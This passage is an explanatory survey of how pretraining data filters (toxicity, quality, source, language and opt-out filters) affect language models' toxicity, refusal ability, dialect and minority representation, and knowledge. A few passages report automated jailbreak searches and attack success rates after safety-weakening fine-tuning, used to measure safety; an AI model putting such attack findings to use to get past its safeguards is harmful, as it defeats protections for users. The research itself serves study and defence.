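In 2025 Li and colleagues approached the question from the other side, with the mixtures of C4 and 4chan posts described earlier. They expected a model that had read more abuse to represent toxicity more distinctly, which would make it easier to suppress. The reasoning starts from the fact that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They defined the entanglement of a feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other:

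entanglement(*i*) = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Here *v*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. When it is high, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from something harmless.

The researchers first tested this on a toy model that had to fit 12 artificial sequence patterns into 4 dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell towards their average as the researchers added more examples of it. This shows that rarity can cause entanglement in a tiny network, but not that toxicity is rare enough in a real corpus for the same thing to happen.

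They then looked for the effect in real models with 1 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on each attention head, a small unit that passes information between words, to separate toxic from harmless Toxigen texts. Heads in the model trained with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average than heads in the model trained on C4 alone, by between 0.67 and 1.18 points. This average gain is small, but the number of very accurate heads grew more noticeably. Those are the heads that matter for steering, a technique that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes.

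The table compares a model trained on C4 alone with one whose corpus was 10% 4chan text. Perspective API scores toxicity from 0 to 100. RealToxicityPrompts is the collection of sentence openings that Longpre and colleagues also used. The loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only: Toxigen | C4 only: RealToxicityPrompts | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
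|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

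The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model on both tests before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment in the table. Preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, gives the most convincing comparison because it left the two models with almost the same loss. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning made much less difference (39.3 against 37.6 on Toxigen).

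The same steering strength did more damage to the 4chan model, so the steering results are better compared at similar losses. Strong steering of the C4 model and medium steering of the 4chan model gave losses of 2.88 and 2.85. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), so its advantage under heavy steering depends on the test.

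Toxicity after steering was lowest with about 10% 4chan text and rose again at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share by experiment, and that they included 25% only to be sure of passing the best point. In their other safety test, they searched automatically for prompts that would make the strongly steered models comply with 200 harmful requests. They succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a gap that could easily be chance with 200 requests.

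The models were also weak. At equal numbers of training tokens, they scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. These scores rule out a collapse in general ability, but a subtle loss would be hard to detect in models so close to chance. And 4chan is a single forum with a distinctive style, so training data that is 10% 4chan isn't equivalent to an unfiltered ordinary corpus.

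### Whether a model must know abuse to refuse it

These results have encouraged a general argument against filtering harmful text. To refuse or avoid something, a model has to recognise it. It learns to do so from examples, most of which it sees in pretraining. Later training can change how a model responds to what it recognises, but can't easily teach it to recognise something new. A model that has never read harmful text will therefore be worse at refusing to produce it.

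The most direct support comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025), which scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. All the models then had the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals, followed by a short round of fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, a kind of fine-tuning known to weaken safety training. Afterwards, the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complied, was 38.8% for the model trained on the raw data and 43.8% for the one trained only on documents scored 0.

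In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) followed up with models of the same size. Straight after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was again the least safe, here compared with models that had also read rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the other models had been shown how to refuse. The error bars reflect repeated sampling of each model's answers but not variation between pretraining runs, so a difference as small as the 5 points in the earlier study could be partly noise.

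A model can lose much of its ability to write harmful text and still mostly recognise it, which undermines the step of the argument that treats the two as one ability. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much setting each weight in a trained model to zero would reduce the model's ability to produce harmful answers. They then zeroed the weights that mattered most for harmful answers and little for ordinary tasks, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total. The models complied with far fewer harmful requests, even under attacks designed to get past refusals, but could still mostly detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

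A model can therefore recognise harm without being able to produce it easily. But these models had ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to recognise harm without ever reading it. Brief fine-tuning on harmful examples brought back much of the lost ability, so the models still had the knowledge. A pretraining filter is less selective, because it removes the text from which a model would learn both to recognise harm and to produce it.

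The argument does not hold for every kind of harmful text. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical knowledge filtered out could still learn to refuse medical questions, and learned it better than unfiltered models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering text related to biological threats, raises the question of why filters seem to give lasting protection against scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. The likely reason is that explaining a laboratory procedure requires particular facts, and a filter can remove most of the documents that contain them, whereas insulting someone requires little beyond ordinary language, which no filter removes. A toxicity filter therefore removes examples that help the model recognise abuse but leaves most of its ability to produce it.

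### Labelling and rewriting instead of removing

Developers still filter such text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from the pretraining corpus. But researchers have been testing ways to keep the text since at least 2023. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labeled text as good or bad during pretraining, then asked the model for good text when generating. In models of around 100 million parameters, this led to less toxic output than fine-tuning after pretraining.

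Two other labelling methods from 2023 added either a toxicity score or a plain sentence about toxicity to each training text. When Li and colleagues compared them with their own method, the labels cut toxicity much more on Toxigen (from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0) than on RealToxicityPrompts (from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1).

Maini and colleagues combined labelling with rewriting. A language model rewrote moderately harmful documents to explain the danger or the history, for example by turning a caption about a lynching postcard into a conversation between a parent and child. Adding the rewritten text brought the attack success rate down to 33.6%. Turning the most harmful documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational articles about why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. Only the first step provides much evidence about whether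 models benefit from reading about harm, because the others teach refusal directly.

The researchers also inserted a special marker at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages. When the model wrote, a search procedure looked one token ahead and discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. With all the methods together, the attack success rate was about 8%. When the marker appeared only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, so the model seems to need the marker while it is first learning from the text.

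Sam and colleagues tested recognition more directly by training classifiers on the models' representations to separate safe from unsafe web text. The classifiers did better the earlier in pretraining the models began to see the rewritten and labelled material, but without the marker an early start helped only slightly. Under ordinary sampling, the safest models were those trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. The best time to start therefore differs between recognition and refusal. Models that started later also saw less of the added material, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of quantity.

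Keeping a version of the harmful text also seemed to preserve knowledge. The model trained with rewritten text from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, while the one trained only on safe text answered 6.0%. Their averages over seven benchmarks were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found that having a large model rewrite the toxic sentences in small models' training data improved performance slightly but reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriter added its own style and biases to the corpus. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) tries to keep rewrites closer to the original by using a small model fine-tuned on toxic text to identify words the rewriter should avoid. It reports that this made the trained models much less toxic and largely preserved the meaning of the text. But a good rewrite removes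 abusive wording as thoroughly as a filter would. Rewriting would probably save the facts in a toxic document but do little for toxicity recognition, which probably requires training on the abuse itself, preferably with a label.

A developer can also filter the model's output instead of the corpus. Welbl and colleagues had their unfiltered model write up to four continuations of each opening and used a separate classifier to choose one with a low toxicity score. This method produced toxic text for 31% of toxic openings, compared with 41% for the model trained with their strictest corpus filter. For harmless openings, the figures were 5% and 17%. An output filter takes extra computation each time the model is used, and its effectiveness depends on how well its classifier recognises abuse.

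## What toxicity filters do to dialects and minority groups

A toxicity filter repeats its classifier's mistakes, which affect some groups more than others. Common classifiers often give high toxicity scores to harmless text in African-American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use, and to harmless text that mentions minorities such as gay people or Muslims. A filter then removes more of this text than of comparable text in White-Aligned English (WAE), the variety associated with white Americans, so the model trains on less of it. Few researchers have trained models to measure how much harm this does. Most of the evidence comes from examining the filters or the discarded text.

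### Why classifiers misjudge harmless text

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the bias to the labelled comments used to train classifiers. Many annotators don't know African American English well and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on these comments learns to treat the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity in themselves.

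The meaning of some words also depends on who uses them. Dodge and colleagues point out that a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed offends people less when a Black speaker uses it than when a white speaker does. C4's blocklist contains that word, so the filter removes any document that includes it, regardless of who wrote it.

Welbl and colleagues measured the bias of Perspective API on TwitterAAE, a public collection of tweets sorted by dialect. A statistical model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and census data on race and ethnicity estimated the dialect of each tweet. They used only tweets that the model assigned to African American English (AAE) or White-Aligned English (WAE) with a probability above 0.8. The AAE tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.36 and the WAE tweets 0.26. Of the AAE tweets, 27.9% scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets. Some of this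 gap may not be error, because the two sets of tweets cover different topics and may contain different amounts of real abuse.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) audits filters that screen what users type into an image generator, comparing the same prompts in standard American English and in several dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, but 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell to 8% for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more of the toxic prompts when they were in dialect. A developer therefore can't assume that a new filter has the same bias as an old one.

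A strict filter may also be more biased than a mild one that uses the same classifier. Welbl and colleagues say that a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 is advisable for moderating comments, and that Jigsaw focused on high scores when reducing bias. They filtered their own training data at thresholds of 0.2 and below, where the classifier is unsure and those corrections may not help.

### What happened to the filtered models

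The most direct evidence comes from the filtered and unfiltered models of Welbl and colleagues. For each group of texts *g* they calculated a loss gap:

loss gap(*g*) = loss of the filtered model on *g* − loss of the unfiltered model on *g*

The subtraction is needed because the unfiltered model already predicted some groups' text worse than others'. Its loss was 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets (perplexities of about 252 and 118). Welbl and colleagues attribute this difference to the scarcity of AAE in C4, where Dodge and colleagues found it in only 0.07% of documents. Filtering raised the loss on both dialects, but more on AAE.

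The texts about different groups were sentences from Wikipedia. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss was higher for women than for men. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss in the unfiltered model (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans), yet its loss rose the most after filtering. A filter can therefore create a disadvantage as well as widen an existing one.

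Welbl and colleagues published these loss gaps as a chart without exact values, and they had no size-matched control. Their strictest filter left only 22% of the documents. A random cut of the same size might also have hurt AAE more than WAE, because a model that sees few examples of a dialect can least afford to lose any. Part of the AAE gap could therefore come from the smaller corpus. That explanation is less convincing for the Wikipedia sentences, since the model had predicted women and men equally well and had found the Hispanic-American text easier than the European-American text. Those gaps probably reflect which documents the filter removed. (Where a loss gap is small, it does not rule out bias.)

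The researchers also prompted the models with tweets and studied their continuations. The table compares the model trained on unfiltered data with the one trained on data filtered at the strictest threshold, 0.05. Human scores range from 0 to 1, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Measure | Model | After AAE tweets | After WAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings with at least one toxic continuation in 25, according to Perspective API | Unfiltered | 72% | 59% |
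| | Filtered | 22% | 14% |
| Average toxicity according to human raters | Unfiltered | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| | Filtered | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |

Perspective API rated both models as writing toxic text more often after African American English (AAE) tweets, but human raters found no such difference. The raters read only 100 continuations for each model and dialect, so they could have missed a modest difference. The automatic measure also counted the worst of 25 attempts, which magnifies small differences in score. Still, the human ratings provide no evidence that the models were more abusive towards AAE speakers, and the classifier's bias alone could explain the gap.

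The same disagreement appeared on other openings and grew with stricter filtering. Across 300 continuations from each model, the correlation between Perspective API's scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 for the most strictly filtered one. After the strongest measures, most of the texts with very high scores were false alarms. For example, a cheerful description of a beer, produced with both the strictest corpus filter and an output filter, scored 0.90.

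Filtering removes much of the real abuse from a model's output, so the classifier's errors probably make up more of what it still flags. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. The share that mentioned "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read a random 50 continuations and judged about a third to be harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear. A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the remaining score would remove a good deal of harmless text about gay people and Muslims.

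Filtering can also help minorities, since it reduced social bias in the small models studied in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. But the same filter could improve what a model associates with a group while making it worse at predicting text by or about that group, which is what the loss gaps measure.

### Fine-tuning and steering are not corpus filters

Many readers know the dialect problem from Xu and colleagues, whose numbers are much more dramatic. Researchers sometimes cite them as evidence about filters for pretraining data. For example, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, cite them, along with Dodge and colleagues, when they write that such filters have harmed several categories of people. But Xu and colleagues didn't filter a pretraining corpus. They took GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on unfiltered toxicity, and tried four ways of making it less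 toxic:

- They fine-tuned it on comments that annotators had labelled harmless.
- With PPLM, they used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it wrote.
- With GeDi, they combined its word probabilities with those of a smaller second model.
- They had it write ten continuations and kept the least toxic one.

All four methods relied on the same public set of labelled comments, so they shared its biases. The researchers then measured perplexity on harmless tweets for every method except the last, which does not change the model's probabilities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on WAE tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. Part of both increases probably came from the difference between online comments and tweets, but that difference affects both kinds of tweet, so it doesn't explain why perplexity rose twice as much on tweets that mention minorities.

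To compare dialects, they used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in WAE, which is a better match than Welbl and colleagues had. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions. As they strengthened GeDi, the ratio climbed to almost 400, and the difference in loss grew from about 1.1 to about 6.

This figure can't be used to predict what a corpus filter would do. GeDi changes the probability of each word directly, and a strong setting can push some probabilities close to zero. A few such words are enough to make a tweet's perplexity enormous. At GeDi's default strength the perplexities were nearly infinite, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison. A corpus filter only reduces how often a model has seen certain words. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the strictest filter raised the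 loss by 0.9 even on the most toxic documents, which it was meant to remove.

Fine-tuning on harmless comments is the closest of the four methods to filtering a corpus. It also hurt performance on AAE more than on WAE, but the model had already learned from AAE text. The result therefore shows how much the model forgot, which may differ from how much a model trained on filtered data would fail to learn.

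The study's human evaluation, which doesn't rely on perplexity, supports its main point. Crowdworkers compared continuations from the treated and untreated models for 100 tweet openings, half in AAE and half in WAE. The treated models' writing was worse after AAE openings than after WAE ones in topic, fluency and style. After AAE openings, for instance, crowdworkers preferred the GeDi-treated model for staying on topic only half as often as they did after WAE openings. This is good evidence that biased labels can damage a model's handling of a dialect, though the size of the damage depends on the method.

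### Counting what the filters remove

Other researchers have examined the filters without training models on the resulting data. Their work shows whose text is missing but only suggests what a model would lose.

Dodge and colleagues sorted C4's documents by dialect, using the same statistical model that sorted TwitterAAE, and calculated how many documents in each dialect the word blocklist had removed.

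| Most likely dialect of the document | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African-American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-Aligned English | 6.2% |

In the published corpus, 97.8% of the documents are in White-aligned English (WAE). The blocklist was also especially likely to remove documents that mention sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample did contain the kind of text the blocklist was meant to catch.

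The dialect figures are unreliable because the statistical model often mislabels text as AAE. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers read 1,054 documents that the model had labelled as AAE, which the paper calls African American Language. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the model rated between 50% and 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The model was trained on tweets and probably transfers poorly to web pages, so the 42% applies to a mixture of real AAE and text that only shares some of its vocabulary.

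Even so, the blocklist seems to remove real AAE. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to look for 17 grammatical features of AAE and found that all of them were rarer after the blocklist was applied. The omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. Of the surviving texts that did contain AAE features, the readers thought that about half were probably not by native speakers. Some came from corporate accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. A model's training data would therefore contain little AAE after this filtering, and what remained would represent the dialect poorly.

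Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters on equal numbers of AAE and WAE documents from one large web corpus. Thirteen gave the AAE documents worse average scores, including the toxicity filter from Dolma, an open corpus. The problem is therefore not limited to simple word lists, though average scores do not show how many documents a filter would remove at a given threshold.

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied mentions of people instead of dialects. They surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent developers tend to keep their filters secret or describe them in a sentence or two. They noted that Dolma's developers were an exception because they checked their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. They then ran seven filters on five samples of an August 2024 Common Crawl archive, each with about 128,000 mentions of people. They linked the names to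 a database of people and counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Postcolonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API at 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
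| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on web pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most. The evidence is clear for C4's blocklist and two of the classifiers, which removed mentions of Western women at three or four times the rate for Western men, but not for Perspective API, where the difference is about four mentions per sample. The results also don't show a consistent bias by origin, since C4's blocklist removed fewer mentions of postcolonial people than of Western people.

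The difference between men and women arises partly because the filters removed sexual text, as intended, and many mentions of women were in that text. Among the Western women whose mentions disappeared, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common occupations of Western women in the samples. The study covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, and it removed single sentences, whereas C4's blocklist drops whole documents.

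The two quality filters had the opposite effect and removed more mentions of men. But they were not a substitute for a toxicity filter, because the stricter one discarded 45% of the sentences yet kept 69% of those the other filters flagged as harmful.

For some groups, quality filters may be a greater problem than toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma predicted queer slang. Terms with lower quality scores were harder to predict, but toxicity scores did not correlate with how well the model predicted a term. The quality result is a correlation across terms rather than an ablation, so the low-scoring terms could be hard to predict for other reasons, such as being rare on the web even before filtering.

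No published ablation of a 2025 or 2026 pretraining filter appears to have tested the trained models on a dialect, and the best direct measurements are still from 2021. Based on work by Deas and colleagues, newer filters probably also reduce the amount of African American English in a corpus, but how much this hurts current models is unknown.

### Measuring and correcting the balance in an image generator

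OpenAI ran into a similar problem with images and tried to correct it. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company prepared the training data for an image generator. Classifiers removed sexual and violent images from hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI chose strict thresholds because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which had not broken any rule.

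To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the filtered images and the other on all of them. The filtered model produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated men almost exclusively. OpenAI suggested that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

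It then used the captions to measure the change across the whole dataset. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. That is small compared with the change in the pictures of chief executives, so word counts over a whole dataset can miss large effects on particular requests.

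The correction gives some of the surviving images more weight in training. OpenAI illustrates it with a dataset of equal numbers of cat and dog images, from which a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images then show cats, and counting every dog image twice restores the balance.

Real images don't come sorted into such groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each. The weight for an image *x* is

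weight(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*)

This estimates how much more common such images were before filtering than after. In the example, dogs fell from 1/2 of the images to 1/3, so each dog gets a weight of 1.5. Cats rose from 1/2 to 2/3, so each cat gets a weight of 0.75, half that of a dog.

If the classifier learned exactly what the filter removes, it would identify every surviving image as one that passed and give them all the same weight. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories of image but not reproduce the filter's decisions.

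With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, and its images became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts where OpenAI had found bias. The method can only give more weight to images that survived the filter, so it cannot bring back a kind of image that the filter removed completely.

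Giving more weight to the AAE documents that passed C4's blocklist would restore the amount of AAE without restoring its variety. By Dodge and colleagues' figures, each would have to count about 1.6 times as much as a WAE document to restore the original balance. But these documents contain none of the listed words and, as Deas and colleagues found, have a different mix of grammatical features.

For its next image generator, OpenAI changed the filters instead. It relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more images to train on and, OpenAI reports, reduced the model's bias against drawing women, though it gives no figures. In an early trial, the people DALL·E 3 drew tended to be white, young and female, so the filter was probably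 only one of several influences on whom the model drew.

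## What quality and source filters take with them

Like filters that target harmful content, quality and source filters remove useful abilities, and it is hard to tell which ones from a filter's label. A source filter removes a whole category of text, such as pages in the wrong language or pages from publishers who object to AI training.

### Quality filters

In 2023 Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 without the text that Google's quality classifier had scored worst, and tested them on question-answering datasets grouped by subject. The table shows the percentage change compared with the model trained on all of C4. Contrast sets are existing questions that people have edited slightly to make them harder.

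| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Average | Books | Academic | Biomedical | Common sense | Contrast sets | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 0.5 | 73% | −3.1 | +2.1 | −2.7 | −2.2 | +1.2 | −6.4 | −5.0 | −4.5 |
| Threshold 0.975 | 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | +4.7 | +6.1 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 84% | +1.0 | −4.0 | −0.3 | +3.7 | +3.2 | +4.9 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
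| Threshold 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.9 | +6.8 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +4.2 | −1.2 | +0.8 |

Every normal filter raised average performance but lowered performance on questions about books, by up to 6.7%. The books category is a single dataset, NarrativeQA, and the researchers trained each model only once. A lucky score for the unfiltered model could explain all four losses, but not the gain under the inverse filter, so the loss is probably real. The loss is surprising because Google trained the classifier to favour text that resembles books and Wikipedia. One possible reason is that NarrativeQA asks about stories, and the classifier may give low scores to the web's informal storytelling and plot summaries.

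Academic and biomedical questions gained the most from the mildest filter, although the classifier gives academic and biomedical writing low scores. This is less surprising because the academic category consists largely of school science exams and reading comprehension tests, and three of the four biomedical datasets are school science tests that also count as academic. Ordinary explanatory web pages contain most of what these tests require, and a quality filter makes such pages a larger share of the corpus. A filter could therefore discard much specialist writing without lowering performance on these questions.

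The normal filters hardly changed performance on Wikipedia and web questions, but the inverse filter lowered it by about 5%. For those questions, keeping the best text seems to matter more than removing the worst.

Quality filtering also improved toxicity recognition, by 1.8% at the strictest threshold. (The caption of the table with these scores describes a decline, but this appears to be a mistake, since the scores rise and the paper's text describes an improvement.) Toxic writing increased too, by 7% to 11%. This may be because text with high toxicity scores tends to have good quality scores, so the filter leaves a higher concentration of it. But that doesn't explain why the inverse filter also increased toxic writing, by 9.7%.

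These models were small, and the benefit of a quality filter tends to fade as developers spend more compute.

### Removing a whole source

Longpre and colleagues also divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained a model without each group. They fine-tuned every model on the same set of questions, then tested it on 27 other datasets. The table shows the percentage change compared with a model trained on the whole Pile.

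| Source removed | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | −3.2 | −6.2 | −2.9 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −8.0 | −4.8 |
| Books | −3.5 | −6.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −6.5 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | −2.0 | −4.1 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| PubMed | −0.3 | −3.0 | +3.9 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −5.9 | −1.2 |
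| Legal | −2.7 | −2.9 | +3.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | −1.3 | −5.3 | +3.0 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −4.4 | −0.3 |
| Code and maths | −0.5 | −3.1 | +2.9 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −5.8 | −0.1 |
| Academic papers | −0.3 | −2.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Chat logs, subtitles and emails | −0.8 | −3.7 | +2.6 | +0.1 | +3.5 | −3.5 | +0.4 |

A source's label predicted the loss well in one case, where removing PubMed's medical papers lowered performance on biomedical questions by 5.8%, more than removing any other source did. But removing academic papers did not lower performance on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9%. Removing books lowered performance most on questions about web pages and common sense, and did not lower it on questions about books.

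The choice of tests is again part of the explanation. The academic source consists of research preprints and grant abstracts, which are of little use in a school exam. The researchers also suggest that Common Crawl, OpenWeb and books cover so many subjects that they supply much of the academic knowledge even when the academic papers are missing. Size matters too, since Common Crawl is the largest source and there were no size-matched controls. But size can't explain everything, because the paper lists the code and maths source as larger than the books (135 gigabytes against 118), yet removing it lowered the average by only 0.1%.

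Individual figures in the table are uncertain. All nine models did worse than the full model on web questions, even the one that lost only chat logs, subtitles and emails, and eight of the nine did better on book questions. The full model probably happened to score high on the web questions and low on the book ones. Comparing the rows with each other avoids this problem. The median change on book questions was +2.6%, so removing books (+1.0%) may have done a little harm, and removing Common Crawl (−2.9%) did much more harm. The PubMed result still holds, since the median change on biomedical questions was only −0.9%.

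Removing books also reduced toxic writing by 6.2%, the most of any source, and toxicity recognition by 1.3%. Removing Wikipedia increased toxic writing by 4.2%. The paper's list of sources puts books at about 14% of the Pile and academic papers at 7%, but its results put them at 7% and 13%, as if the two had been swapped. Books are the most toxic source, so the fall in toxic writing after removing them suggests that only the sizes are wrong and the results belong to the right sources.

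### English-only filters

Many developers keep only English text. The best controlled test of this choice comes from models that match images with captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained such models on three versions of a large web dataset: pairs with English captions, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models with different seeds on each version, using 10 billion pairs per model. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

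| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks around the world | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Naming household items in 63 countries | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Guessing the country of a photo (25 examples per country) | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption of an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

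The English-only models did best on ImageNet and COCO, the two standard tests, whose images come mostly from Western countries. They were worse at recognising things from the rest of the world, and one identified the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. English-only training reduced accuracy on household items mainly for poor households. The English-only models named 29.9% of the items correctly in homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% in the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. Adding the translated pairs narrowed the gap to 27.4 points.

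Pouget and colleagues did not compare the English subset with a random subset of the same size, and its pairs must have been repeated more often in training. But a shortage of data would probably have lowered scores on the standard tests too, and those scores were higher. The losses on landmarks and countries are therefore more likely due to the missing content. They also remained when the researchers applied a quality filter that discarded about 60% of the data.

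The order of training affected how well models did on each kind of test. A model trained on English pairs, then on all the translated pairs for the last sixth of training, scored 46.2% on landmarks, recovering less than half of the loss. With all pairs for the last third, the score was 49.2%, almost as high as that of a model trained on them throughout. A model trained in the opposite order, with only English pairs for the last sixth, matched the English-only models on ImageNet but kept only about a third of the advantage on landmarks.

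These are image models, and a text model may lose different things. The mechanism is probably similar, though, because pages in other languages describe places and customs that English pages mention less often.

### Opt-outs and copyright

Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away, and since mid-2023 many have blocked AI companies' crawlers. Common Crawl obeys the file but keeps pages it copied before the owner objected. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, which cut its tokens by 8%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version.

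Over ten standard tests, the model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8 and the unfiltered model averaged 42.5. This small lead depends on one test, WinoGrande, in which the model chooses between two words to complete a sentence. The filtered model scored 57.5 on it and the unfiltered model scored 52.2, where guessing gives 50. Without WinoGrande, the filtered model is 0.3 points behind. The difference in general ability is therefore small, and its direction is unclear.

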